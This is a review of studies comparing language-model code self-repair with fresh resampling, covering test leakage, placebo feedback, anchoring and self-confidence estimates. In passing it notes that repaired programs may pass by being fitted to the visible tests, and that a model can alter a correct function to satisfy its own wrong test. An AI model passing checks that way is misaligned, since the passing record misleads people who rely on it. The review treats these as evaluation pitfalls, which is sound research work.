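
Olausson and colleagues made that comparison for code in 2023, and their study appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the following year. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The model writes n_p programs independently of one another.
2. An interpreter runs them on the task's tests. If any program passes, the procedure stops. Otherwise the interpreter returns the crash message, or an input on which the output was wrong together with the expected output.
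3. The model explains what is wrong with each program.
4. It writes a repaired version, having seen the task, the failed program, the error and the explanation.

When one model does everything, it writes the explanation and the repair in a single reply, and n_fr is the number of these replies per failed program.

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a harder collection of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. Running every combination of n_p and n_fr separately would have taken too much compute, so the team generated one large set of programs and repairs per task and drew 1,000 random subsets from it for each combination.

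For GPT-4 on APPS, whether self-repair beat fresh sampling depended on how the budget was divided between first programs and repairs. With ten first programs and one repair of each (20 programs in total), the pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples. With two first programs and ten repairs of each (22 in total), it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh samples. If fresh sampling had solved 60% of the tasks in both cases, self-repair would have solved 63% in the first and about 58% in the second.

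The second arrangement stakes everything on two starting points. If both programs rest on a misreading of the task, all twenty repairs start from a misreading. Olausson and colleagues found that extra first programs helped every model, while extra repairs of the same program were rarely worth their cost. In the best arrangement, GPT-4 beat fresh sampling by 8% on APPS. GPT-3.5 gained slightly there, and only with many first programs. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly everything, up to 3%. (These are all relative gains in the pass rate, like the ratios above.)

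Both GPT models gained more from self-repair on harder problems, up to 34% for GPT-3.5 at competition level. This large relative gain may amount to only a few problems, because there were only 60 at that level and 1.5% of GPT-3.5's repairs on them passed. Code Llama, the weakest model, benefited less as the problems got harder. A likely reason for the mixed pattern is that easy problems are easy both to repair and to solve afresh, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

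Counting tokens instead of programs left the main trends unchanged. Repair did somewhat worse when the team simulated a user who works on one program until giving up on it, then starts another, especially on problems that the model usually solved anyway.

### Better explanations, from a stronger model or a person

Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model explain the weaker model's errors to test whether poor diagnosis was limiting repair. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it explained its own errors, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 explained them and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's rate from 4.7% to 11.5%. Repair with a stronger model's explanations beat fresh sampling from the weaker model at every budget.

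Code Llama could evidently write many of the fixes once GPT-4 explained what to fix. But the result reflects the abilities of both models, and a budget that counts their tokens equally understates the cost. Someone who can pay for GPT-4's explanations could also ask GPT-4 to write the program.

The team also asked 16 people, 15 of them graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs from 20 APPS tasks. People wrote two explanations for each program and GPT-4 wrote another two. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for every explanation. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time when they were based on GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time when they were based on people's. On competition-level tasks, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People expressed uncertainty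 in 7 explanations, and GPT-4 did so in none.

This was strong evidence that GPT-4 could repair more errors than it could diagnose. But the comparison did not show that people and GPT-4 used the same effort, since nobody recorded how long the people took. The people saw the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, and could search online for help. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, 14 of them introductory.

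All these models are now outdated. The study's lasting contribution is its design, and the obvious question is whether newer models, which understand error messages better, are good enough at self-repair to reverse the result.

### Do newer models change the result?

Arimbur argues that they largely do. He gave seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemini families up to five attempts per problem and showed them the error message after each failure. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on a cleaned version of MBPP. Between 76% and 95% of the gain came in the first two repair rounds.

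These are gains over the first attempt, so they don't answer the question of cost. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five fresh programs for each HumanEval problem:

| Model | Repair, up to 5 attempts | Tokens | 5 fresh programs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
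| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Repair scored higher than resampling for two models, the same for one and lower for the smallest. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more useful than the variety of fresh attempts as models get stronger. This is plausible, but HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 2.4-point gain for Llama 3.3 70B amounts to four problems. In another part of the study, the same model attempted all the problems three times with the same first prompt, and its first-attempt score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1%, a wider gap than the one between repair and resampling.

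The token columns do not compare the two methods under the same stopping rule. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-sampling figure counts five programs for every problem, even those the first program solved. Both methods had the same tests, so sampling could have stopped early too. Llama 3.3 70B used about 282 tokens per fresh program. If 80% of its first programs passed, and it drew all four remaining programs for each problem whose first program failed, it would need 296 programs, or about 83,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 that repair used. The claim that repair is always more token-efficient therefore depends on the stopping rule.

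The two arms also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Arimbur ran repair at 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and fresh sampling at 0.8. A low temperature tends to give a better first program and a high one gives more variety, so it is hard to know which arm the difference favoured. Arimbur acknowledges the problem and says a fairer test would also run repair at a higher temperature.

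On the other hand, Arimbur's results may understate the benefit of repair because his repair prompt was plain. When he asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of the error before fixing it, the gain after two rounds rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points, though some of that increase may again be variation between sessions. Both benchmarks are also easy and have been public for years, so the models may have seen the problems in training. On 50 harder competition problems, repair raised the scores of all four models he tried, but he didn't compare it with fresh sampling there.

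Modern models seem to gain more from error messages than Code Llama did. Repair also now seems competitive with resampling on short problems, though the evidence that repair is better is weak.

### What the error message gives away

The most striking result in Arimbur's study is a gain of up to 30 points on MBPP, but the study does not compare it with fresh attempts at the same cost. There is also reason to expect a large gain on MBPP even from a model that is bad at debugging.

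In Arimbur's set-up, the first prompt contained only the function's name, its inputs and a short description. Many MBPP descriptions leave out part of the task. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), which introduced MBPP, gives the example of a function that counts the most common words in a dictionary. Only the tests show that it should return the four most common words, in descending order of frequency, so a model that returns all the words hasn't misread the description. When a test fails, the error message can show the expected output, and the model can use it to work out what the user wanted. Fresh attempts are made without this information, so the model has to guess.

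Several of Arimbur's results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt but only 63.8% of MBPP problems, and its MBPP score rose to 86.8% after it received one error message per failed problem. Models also repaired about 63% of wrong-output errors on MBPP, compared with 45% on HumanEval, whose descriptions often include examples. Arimbur suggests instead that MBPP problems are shorter, which makes their errors easier to diagnose, and that low first scores leave more room to improve. Formatting also affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score on HumanEval was low partly because its reasoning text interfered with code extraction, and repairing such a failure requires no better understanding of the problem.

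Arimbur did not measure how much of the MBPP gain comes from disclosure. An evaluator could do so by adding a condition in which the first prompt already contains the tests that later produce the error messages. Any remaining gain from repair would come from running the code or from having another attempt. This applies Kamoi and colleagues' fairness test to a part of the feedback that existed before the first draft.

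### When the same tests give feedback and the score

Arimbur scored programs on the same tests that supplied the feedback, as did Olausson and colleagues. A repaired program may pass because the model fixed the fault or because it fitted the program to the tests it had seen. Fresh programs can't be fitted to the tests in this way, so the scoring favours repair even when the budgets match. Scoring on hidden tests, as Chen, Lin and colleagues did on MBPP, guards against this.

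Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, measured the effect on 75 bugs from a dozen open-source Python projects. An agent based on GPT-5.4-mini, which could run commands and tests, made six attempts at each bug, and 181 of these attempts failed. Each failed attempt was followed by five new ones, all starting from the original code. One was a plain retry with the original prompt. The other four each added a different record of the failure: the transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written about it, an automatic digest of the failing tests, or the lesson and the digest together.

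On the tests that had revealed the bug, all four records seemed to help. Plain retries fixed 29.8% of the failures, and retries with a record fixed between 35.4% and 39.8%. The team then ran the successful programs on each project's full test suite.

| Record shown to the agent | Fixed, by the bug's own tests | Successful retries that failed other tests | Passed the full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
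| None | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

The advantage of the lesson and digest together fell from 9.9 points to 2.8, and the lesson alone moved from third place to first. Agents that had seen detailed test output from the failed attempt more often produced programs that failed elsewhere. The numbers are small, and Ye and colleagues decided on this check after seeing the main results. Some of the failed tests concerned only formatting or timing, and excluding them weakened the pattern but did not remove it. Still, the choice of scoring tests changed the ranking, which is a good reason to keep some tests out of the feedback agents receive.

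### Does repair reach problems that sampling cannot?

A repair loop might solve roughly the same problems as fresh sampling, only sooner, or it might solve problems that the model would almost never solve through fresh attempts. The second finding would matter much more in a risk assessment, because a low score from independent attempts would then badly understate what the system can do.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which is listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML (it is unclear whether as a main-conference or a workshop paper), mostly supports the first possibility. The study gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair their programs on four sets of Python and Java problems. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if all first attempts had failed.

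This means that most recoveries happened on tasks the model could already do, not that a success in another attempt helped the repair. If a model solves one task 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, at least one of five first programs will pass in 83% of cases on the first task and in 2.5% on the second. Sorting tasks by whether a first program passed therefore largely sorts them by difficulty, and fresh attempts would also succeed far more often in the easier group. Measuring what the feedback added would require comparing repairs with fresh attempts within each group.

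Successful repairs are most interesting on tasks where every first program failed. Suppose 200 fresh programs all fail, so the success rate is very probably below 1.5%, and then 5 of 20 independently drawn repairs pass hidden tests. At a success rate of 1.5%, the chance of five or more successes in 20 is about 1 in 100,000. The evaluator could conclude that the model can do something with feedback that it almost never does without it. A successful repair after only five or ten failed first programs is much weaker evidence, since the model may have succeeded with a few more fresh attempts.

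The first repair produced 53% of the total improvement. By then, the programs that would eventually recover led the others by 46 percentage points in the share of tests passed. About 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. The figure was about 49% when the model saw its full history of attempts. Showing the history didn't raise the recovery rate, and it lowered results on competition problems by 7.5 points.

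Those repeats make a failure weaker evidence that the model *cannot* do the task. Nine repairs that reproduce the first wrong program add almost nothing to the evidence from that program, whereas ten fresh programs that all fail are ten samples of what the model can write. An evaluator who wants to show that the model cannot do the task should count the distinct programs and start afresh when the loop begins to repeat itself.

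Success also depended on the task for the agents that Ye and colleagues studied. Of the agents' 181 failures, 63 stayed unsolved in all five retries and 17 were solved in all five. Whether a retry succeeded depended far more on which failure the agent was retrying than on what it knew about the earlier attempt.

### Agents that work on whole repositories

Short exercises are a poor guide to how well self-repair works for an agent that spends many steps searching a large codebase. The agent's failed attempt may yield useful knowledge of where the fault lies, which a fresh start would discard. No published study seems to have compared self-repair with fresh attempts at the same cost in this setting using a model from the second half of 2026. The closest is by Ye and colleagues, who tested two models from March 2026.

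They report costs in dollars, which allows a rough correction. A plain retry cost about $0.021. The transcript added $0.004 and the lesson $0.009, so the price of a retry with a lesson would buy 1.43 plain retries. Extra retries add less than the first because some failures hardly ever get fixed. If two plain retries of the same failure have the correlation that Ye and colleagues found for retries in general (0.40), a second retry would raise the share fixed from 29.8% to about 42%, and the extra 0.43 of a retry would raise it to about 35%. At equal cost, the lesson's advantage over plain retries then shrinks from 7 points to about 2. The transcript costs less, and its advantage shrinks only from 9 points to about 7.

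None of the original differences was statistically significant, however. After 46 of the 75 bugs, the transcript appeared to add 18.6 points, with a small p-value, but on the other 29 it did 5.9 points worse than a plain retry. Ye and colleagues estimate that detecting a true gain of 7 points would take between two and six times as many bugs as they had. GPT-5.4, the larger of the two models, left only 85 failures to retry, and its results were even less precise. The transcript added 10.6 points, plus or minus about 19. Comparisons of repair strategies on a few dozen repository tasks will probably reflect mostly which tasks were included.

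Other studies examine when an agent should abandon an attempt and start over. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted 30 agent runs, eight times each, with only the budget the original run had left. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The researchers had picked the restart points because restarting looked better there, so the result does not apply to a typical moment in a run. Current models also have difficulty choosing when to restart. When GPT-6 Astra chose the restart points, expected success fell by 7 points, partly because judges of its generation also restarted runs that would have succeeded.

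In *PAUSE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new plans for 223 failed repository tasks, and an agent carried them out. The agent solved 79 of the tasks when it resumed from the point before the failed attempt's first edit, and 81 when it started over with the same plans. Over the full benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent used a third fewer tokens when resuming and scored nearly the same. Here the record of the failed attempt saved tokens but did not help the agent solve more tasks. Since a separate planner supplied the plans, this isn't strictly self-repair.

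A team may also want to hold waiting time equal. *SWE-Lego* (2026) did this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and compared longer runs with several runs in parallel. Longer runs helped more at first, but their benefit levelled off and parallel runs became the better use of the time.

### Where revision clearly wins

Revision can beat sampling by a wide margin on other kinds of tasks. In *SimAuthor* (2026), a model writes scientific simulation programs and improves them over 100 attempts. For about the same number of tokens, the model could write 380 independent programs. The revised programs scored higher than the best of the 380 on all six tasks, in one case 0.557 against 0.298. Going from 100 to 380 independent programs usually helped only modestly.

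The scoring probably explains the difference. A simulator can be partly right, so a model can keep what works and build on it with each revision. A programming exercise scored only as pass or fail gives the model much less to build on, and the model may need to replace a wrong approach altogether.

Fresh attempts also lose some of their value when nobody can tell which one is right. In the tool-use tasks of *RubricRefine* (2026), a model checked programs against a list of requirements before running them. One round of revision raised the success rate by 17 points on average, more than generating four additional programs and using the same list to choose among the five. This baseline is weaker than pass@5 because an imperfect checker may pass over a working program. Later rounds of revision added almost nothing. By contrast, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) checked small code models' programs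 against a reference solution and found that asking again without showing the failed program worked better than self-repair.

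## Finding out which part of the feedback produces the repair

A repair prompt usually has several parts. For the faulty median function, it might contain the program, a statement that the program failed, the test output (for 1, 2, 3, 4 expected 2.5, got 3) and a request to explain the error before fixing it. If the next program passes, any of these parts could have helped, and so could having a second attempt. If repair does worse than blind resampling, one part may have done harm while another did some good. An evaluator can find out which parts help or harm by adding them one at a time.

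### Four kinds of retry

The model first attempts every task once. For each task it fails, the evaluator runs four separate series of retries, which differ only in what follows the original question:

- **Blind resampling** adds nothing, so the model sees the original question again.
- **Placebo feedback** adds the failed program and a notice that it is incorrect, without a reason.
- **Test output** adds the failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected result and the actual result.
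- **Reflection** adds the same test output and asks the model to explain the failure in words before it rewrites the program.

Blind resampling measures the gain from another attempt alone. Comparing it with placebo feedback shows how much the model gains or loses from seeing its failed program and being told that the program failed. Test output adds information about the error, and reflection adds the model's own diagnosis. Only the gain from reflection bears directly on self-critique, because the rest of the prompt comes from the first attempt or from running the tests.

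The four series need the same first attempts, the same number of retries and the same nonzero temperature. At temperature 0, blind resampling would produce the same program every time. Each series ends as soon as a program passes the tests, so even blind resampling measures the model together with the tests.

### Small models did better without their failed programs

The independent researcher Yuvraj Verma ran this design in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a preprint from July 2026. Verma tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model had up to eight retries per failed task, all at temperature 0.8.

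| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo feedback | Test output | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model failed 164 tasks at first. Blind resampling solved 69 of them, a gain of 18.3 percentage points, and each of the other three methods solved 46, a gain of 12.2 points. Blind resampling also used about half as many output tokens as repair with test output. Someone who compared test output only with the first attempt would conclude that the feedback worked, because they would not see that blind resampling gained more.

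At 7B, reflection scored 0.8 points higher than blind resampling. That is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be due to chance, and reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Test output scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than placebo feedback at the three model sizes, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Each model had only 110 to 164 failed tasks, so a true gain of two or three points could easily go undetected. Reflection scored 0, 0.8 and 1.8 points higher than test output but used two to three times as many output tokens. There is stronger evidence that seeing the failed program does harm. Placebo feedback scored 6.1 points lower than blind resampling at 1.5B and 6.9 points lower at 3B, and both differences were statistically significant.

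Verma took the test output used as feedback from the same tests that scored the programs. Leaking scoring tests in this way usually favours repair, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments, so it cannot explain why repair lost.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency to write nearly the same program again when the failed one is in the prompt. To measure it, Verma compared the text of each attempt with the previous one and counted the two as near-copies if their similarity was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that saw their failed program produced near-copies in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. A near-copy can still be correct, since changing one character is enough to fix some bugs, but a near-copy of a wrong approach wastes a retry.

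Reflection reduced the share of near-copies by about a third compared with test output. At 3B and 7B, it also scored highest of the three conditions that showed the failed program. This fits the explanation, although the differences in score were small.

The penalty also appeared in other set-ups. The main experiments used compressed models. With test output instead of blind resampling, the uncompressed 1.5B model lost 6.3 points and the compressed version lost 6.1. DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company, lost 13.8 points with placebo feedback at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B.

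Verma also considered whether any extra code in the prompt would distract a small model. Adding two solved examples from other tasks changed the results by no more than about three points, which Verma takes as evidence that the harm comes from the model's own failed attempt rather than from extra code in general. This control is rather weak, because it measured first attempts instead of retries and the added programs were correct. A wrong program for the same task, written by another model, would have been a closer match.

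Over six combinations of model and precision, the penalty was smaller where first attempts succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma interprets this as anchoring doing less harm when the program in the prompt is closer to correct. Part of the correlation arises because only failed tasks get retries. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed 80% of the tasks and the 7B Qwen model 29%, so the penalty could affect far more of the weaker model's tasks. Dividing each penalty by the share of failed tasks gives a loss of 14 to 18 per 100 failed tasks for the four weakest combinations, about 11 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and about 7 for the 7B Qwen model. The penalty therefore still seems to shrink as models improve, but only two of the six combinations show this.

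### A study in which test output beat a placebo

A month earlier, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, had reported that test output does carry useful information. İşcan used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept only tasks on which eight earlier programs had all failed the public tests, which left 290 task-model pairs. The model had four attempts in each condition, and a task counted as solved only if a single program passed both the public tests and hidden tests.

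The study used a stricter placebo than Verma's. The model saw the failed program along with general programming advice, written in as many bullet points as the real list of failed test cases would have had. A difference in results between the two kinds of feedback would therefore be hard to attribute to the prompt's layout.

| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
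| Notice of failure | 23 |
| Failed test cases | 15 |
| Failed program and notice | 8 |
| Failed program, notice and general advice | 11 |
| Failed program, notice and failed test cases | 26 |

The version with failed test cases solved 22 tasks that the version with general advice missed, and missed 7 that the other solved. A split this uneven would be very unlikely (p = 0.004) if the content of the bullet points made no difference. But blind resampling solved 26 tasks, as many as the version with failed test cases. Each of these two methods solved 20 that the other missed, so a loop that alternated between them might do better than either, though İşcan did not test this.

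The failed program with only a notice, which is Verma's placebo feedback, did far worse than blind resampling here too. The notice without the program did almost as well as blind resampling, so the harm came from the program or from the longer prompt, which this experiment can't separate. The result for test cases without the program suggests that length may matter. Anchoring cannot explain why these prompts solved only 15 tasks, because they contained no program to copy. (Chance might: a gap this large would turn up about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good.)

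Both studies thus found that feedback helped small models no more than fresh attempts would have. Their results differ on whether test output helps more than a placebo, and the choice of tasks may be one reason. Verma's models retried every task they had failed once, including many they could solve simply by trying again, so the test output had less room to help. The prompts also differed. İşcan listed up to six failed test cases and showed the program that had passed the most public tests so far, while Verma showed the previous attempt.

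However, chance probably explains much of the earlier result. On 60 further combinations of task and model, the models did slightly better with the placebo than with the failed test cases, solving three tasks only with the placebo and one only with the test cases. İşcan then ran a new experiment on 69 combinations where the best program so far had passed at least a third of the public tests, because test output had seemed most useful there. This time, test output led to one more solved task than the placebo and six more than blind resampling, but neither difference was statistically significant.

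İşcan wrote down the main hypotheses and statistical tests before the run, which protects against picking favourable comparisons afterwards. The hypotheses came from an earlier run on the same 290 combinations, though, so the new run could show that the pattern wasn't an accident of particular outputs but not that it holds on other tasks.

### When the model writes its own tests

In both studies the test output was correct. Outside benchmarks, a developer may have no tests and ask the model to write them, as in the Reflexion experiments. The expected results in those tests are only the model's guesses.

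Suppose the model writes a correct median function and then a test that expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The function returns 2.5 and fails. The loop reports an error, and the model "repairs" the function until it returns 3. A faulty function with the same mistake as the test would have passed from the start. A wrong test can therefore lead the model to break a correct program or let a faulty one pass, and in both cases the record shows a program that passes its tests.

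The damage from incorrect tests depends on how often the model's first program is correct. Suppose the model writes five tests per task, and each has a 5% chance of specifying the wrong result. If these mistakes are independent, about 23% of correct programs will fail at least one test (1 − 0.95⁵). Suppose also that the tests catch 75% of wrong programs. On 100 easy tasks where the model gets 80 right, 15 wrong programs and about 18 correct ones fail, so more than half of the programs it tries to repair are already correct. On 100 hard tasks where it gets 30 right, about 52 wrong programs and 7 correct ones fail.

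The main finding of *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Xiancai Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits this calculation. Debugging from the results of self-written tests worked poorly on basic Python problems but showed some promise on competition problems. The paper attributes the difficulty to bias from the tests. Models did better when they looked at the values of variables during execution instead of whether the tests passed. These values show what a program does, so the model doesn't have to guess the right output beforehand. Self-written tests are not necessarily reliable on hard problems, though, because the model will probably also get more of the expected results wrong there.

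An evaluator can measure how often the self-written tests are wrong by running them on reference solutions. Any test that a correct solution fails is wrong, and the evaluator should report the share of such tests next to the repair score. It would also help to run the four conditions twice, once with the self-written tests and once with trusted ones. The difference between the two repair scores in the test-output condition is then how much the model's wrong expectations lower the score.

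### Whether models use good feedback

If a model fails to repair its program after accurate feedback, the feedback may have contained too little information, or the model may have been unable to use it. Olausson and colleagues showed that better explanations, from a stronger model or a person, lead to more repairs. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much nearly ideal explanations help. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and explained each mistake. A filter removed the final answer from its explanations. The models solving the problems, which included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had up to ten rounds.

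Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the 2024 AIME, a competition maths test, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the level the team estimated they would reach if they used all the feedback. On GPQA the gap was 3% to 8%. The team used o4-mini to classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors on four of the benchmarks. It classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to apply sound feedback, depending on the benchmark and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. This category covers two quite different failures, ignoring the advice and trying to follow it but being unable to carry out the step.

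*Feedback Friction* also tested the Llama models with placebo feedback, which told the solver only that its answer was wrong. Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points (eight of the 30 problems) more than with the placebo. The content of the feedback clearly mattered, unlike in Verma's experiments. However, someone who knows the solution can give most of it away without stating the final answer. The Llama models also ran at temperature 0, which probably weakened the placebo by making it harder for a model to leave its first approach. The study had no blind-resampling condition that could settle this.

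In a separate study, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used tasks that a program can check completely, so the quality of the feedback was not in doubt. They asked 19 models to write texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each draft, the checker listed every remaining violation, and the model had eight revisions to fix them all. Average success over three kinds of rule ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Between these extremes, model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, slightly more than the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. The quality of the first draft did not explain the gaps either. When both models revised the same drafts, written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the rules in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%.

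One of the team's experiments tests more directly than a placebo can whether a model uses the information in the feedback. They kept a draft fixed and changed only how many words the feedback asked the model to add or remove. A model that uses the feedback should change its edit to match. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close, while the typical edit by Qwen3 30B-A3B left the word count unchanged for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. An evaluator of code repair could similarly show a model the same failed program with the output of different failed tests, and check whether it changes the part of the program that each test exercises.

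In these tasks too, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, depending on the kind of rule. In runs that had begun to repeat, the team deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and feedback. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of writing something new in the next round by 42 percentage points, but it raised final success by only 11 points, to 22%. Repetition is therefore only part of the problem, because a model that stops repeating itself still has to find a correct answer.

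Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for the source of the repetition in the probabilities that models assign to text. Let C be everything in the prompt before a failed action a, such as a tool call, and let o be the error message that followed. The study defines the corrective gain as

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

G is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the action. G was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, the probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 6% to 54% when the prompt included that call and its error message.

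Gumaan tested whether the models had misread the error by replacing the message with an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the text of the failed call in the prompt. In a second test, on program repair, error messages pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but the pull towards copying it was typically about 60 times as strong. Gumaan created the failures by altering correct tool calls and programs, which gave every model identical items, so the tests don't show how strongly a model repeats its own mistakes.

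Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat it made no useful difference. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common. The apparent conflict with Verma's results comes from a difference in temperature. Gumaan's agents always chose the most likely next word, so the same prompt produced the same call again, whereas Verma's models sampled at random.

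Larger models may also benefit from a cleaner prompt, though the evidence is hard to interpret. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to correct the error inside the earlier answer, then let the original model continue from there. This worked better than ordinary feedback in a new message for five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On GPQA, it raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 5.6% to 53.2%, while ordinary feedback raised it to 27.0%. But Gemma also reached 51.6% when it saw the corrected answer in a new message, with the whole faulty conversation still in the prompt. In this case, nearly all of the advantage over ordinary feedback came from the stronger model's correction, and very little came from removing the old error.

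### What an evaluator may infer

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks at the first attempt. When allowed the same number of retries in each condition, it solves 52% with blind resampling, 50% with placebo feedback, 61% with test output and 62% with reflection. Of the 22-point gain, 12 points come from having more attempts and a test that recognises success, 9 from the test output, and 1 from the model's written diagnosis. A report that the model "improves from 40% to 62% by correcting its own errors" would therefore be wrong about most of the gain.

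The nine-point gain is real and may be the most useful result for a firm that plans to run the model with a good test suite. But it measures the model together with those tests and provides little evidence about its self-critique. A team whose tests are sparse, slow or self-written should not expect the same gain. The evaluator should therefore report what the test output contained, including whether it showed the expected result.

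Even a large gain from reflection isn't enough to show self-critique, because writing a diagnosis also gives the model more room to reason. The evaluator could control for this by asking the model to reason about the original task at similar length without seeing the failed program, or by replacing its diagnosis with one it wrote for a different failure. If the repair rate hardly changes, the content of the diagnosis did not produce the gain.

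If test output does no better than a placebo, the model may be unable to use the information, or the harm from a longer prompt may cancel the information's benefit. Showing the model the test output without the failed program, as İşcan did, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### From small models to frontier models

Nobody seems to have published all four conditions for a frontier model that repairs code. Verma's and İşcan's models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the penalty was already small at that size. In Gumaan's tests, the larger model in each family was also less prone to repetition. If that trend continued, the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. Gumaan gives the estimate to warn against relying on it.

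The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* are strong evidence that frontier models can satisfy precise written rules when a checker lists their errors. They are weaker evidence of the feedback's value, because they include first drafts that were already correct and the study had no blind-resampling condition. A word-count error is also much easier to act on than a failed test in a large program. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* still found long runs of identical wrong programs among models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

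Self-repair did worse than resampling in a 1.5B model, but that doesn't mean it will in a frontier model. The small-model studies still justify asking for the comparison, because self-repair that gained 12 points over the first attempt did worse than blind resampling.

Running that comparison on a frontier model requires harder tasks. A model that solves 95% of MBPP+ at the first attempt leaves only 19 failures to retry. Two conditions would have to differ on at least six of those, all in the same direction, for the difference to be significant on the usual test.

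## Asking a model how likely it is to have succeeded

All the repair loops described so far relied on tests to tell whether a program worked. Where there are no tests, or they take too long to run on every output, an evaluator can ask the model for the probability that it succeeded. A firm might then merge every patch rated above 90% and send the rest to a reviewer. This saves work only if the model tends to give good patches higher ratings than bad ones.

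### How to ask

The question has to define success, because a model may otherwise count a half-finished task as a success. A prompt in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines partial completion, wrong arguments and unrequested actions as failures. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the agent succeeded, and gives the probability that this answer is correct. A "No" with a probability of 0.8 therefore means a 20% chance of success. A script that recorded it as 80% would turn the most confident predictions of failure into confident predictions of success.

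If the evaluator asks for an estimate before the task, the model sees the description and perhaps the files, but it must not start work, or its estimate will partly reflect a solution it has already begun. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, blocked editing and code execution at this stage. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off hidden reasoning for short tasks, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its estimate. To ask during the task, the evaluator interrupts the model at fixed points, such as after every tool call. If the evaluator asks afterwards, the model sees the finished work but not the hidden test results.

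The ideal answer depends on whether the model is asked before or after its attempt. If a model solves a task in half of its attempts, the best estimate beforehand is 50%. Afterwards, a perfect reviewer would give 100% to the attempts that worked and 0% to the others. Estimates made after the attempt should therefore be more accurate, and it is a bad sign if they are not.

### Why one score is not enough

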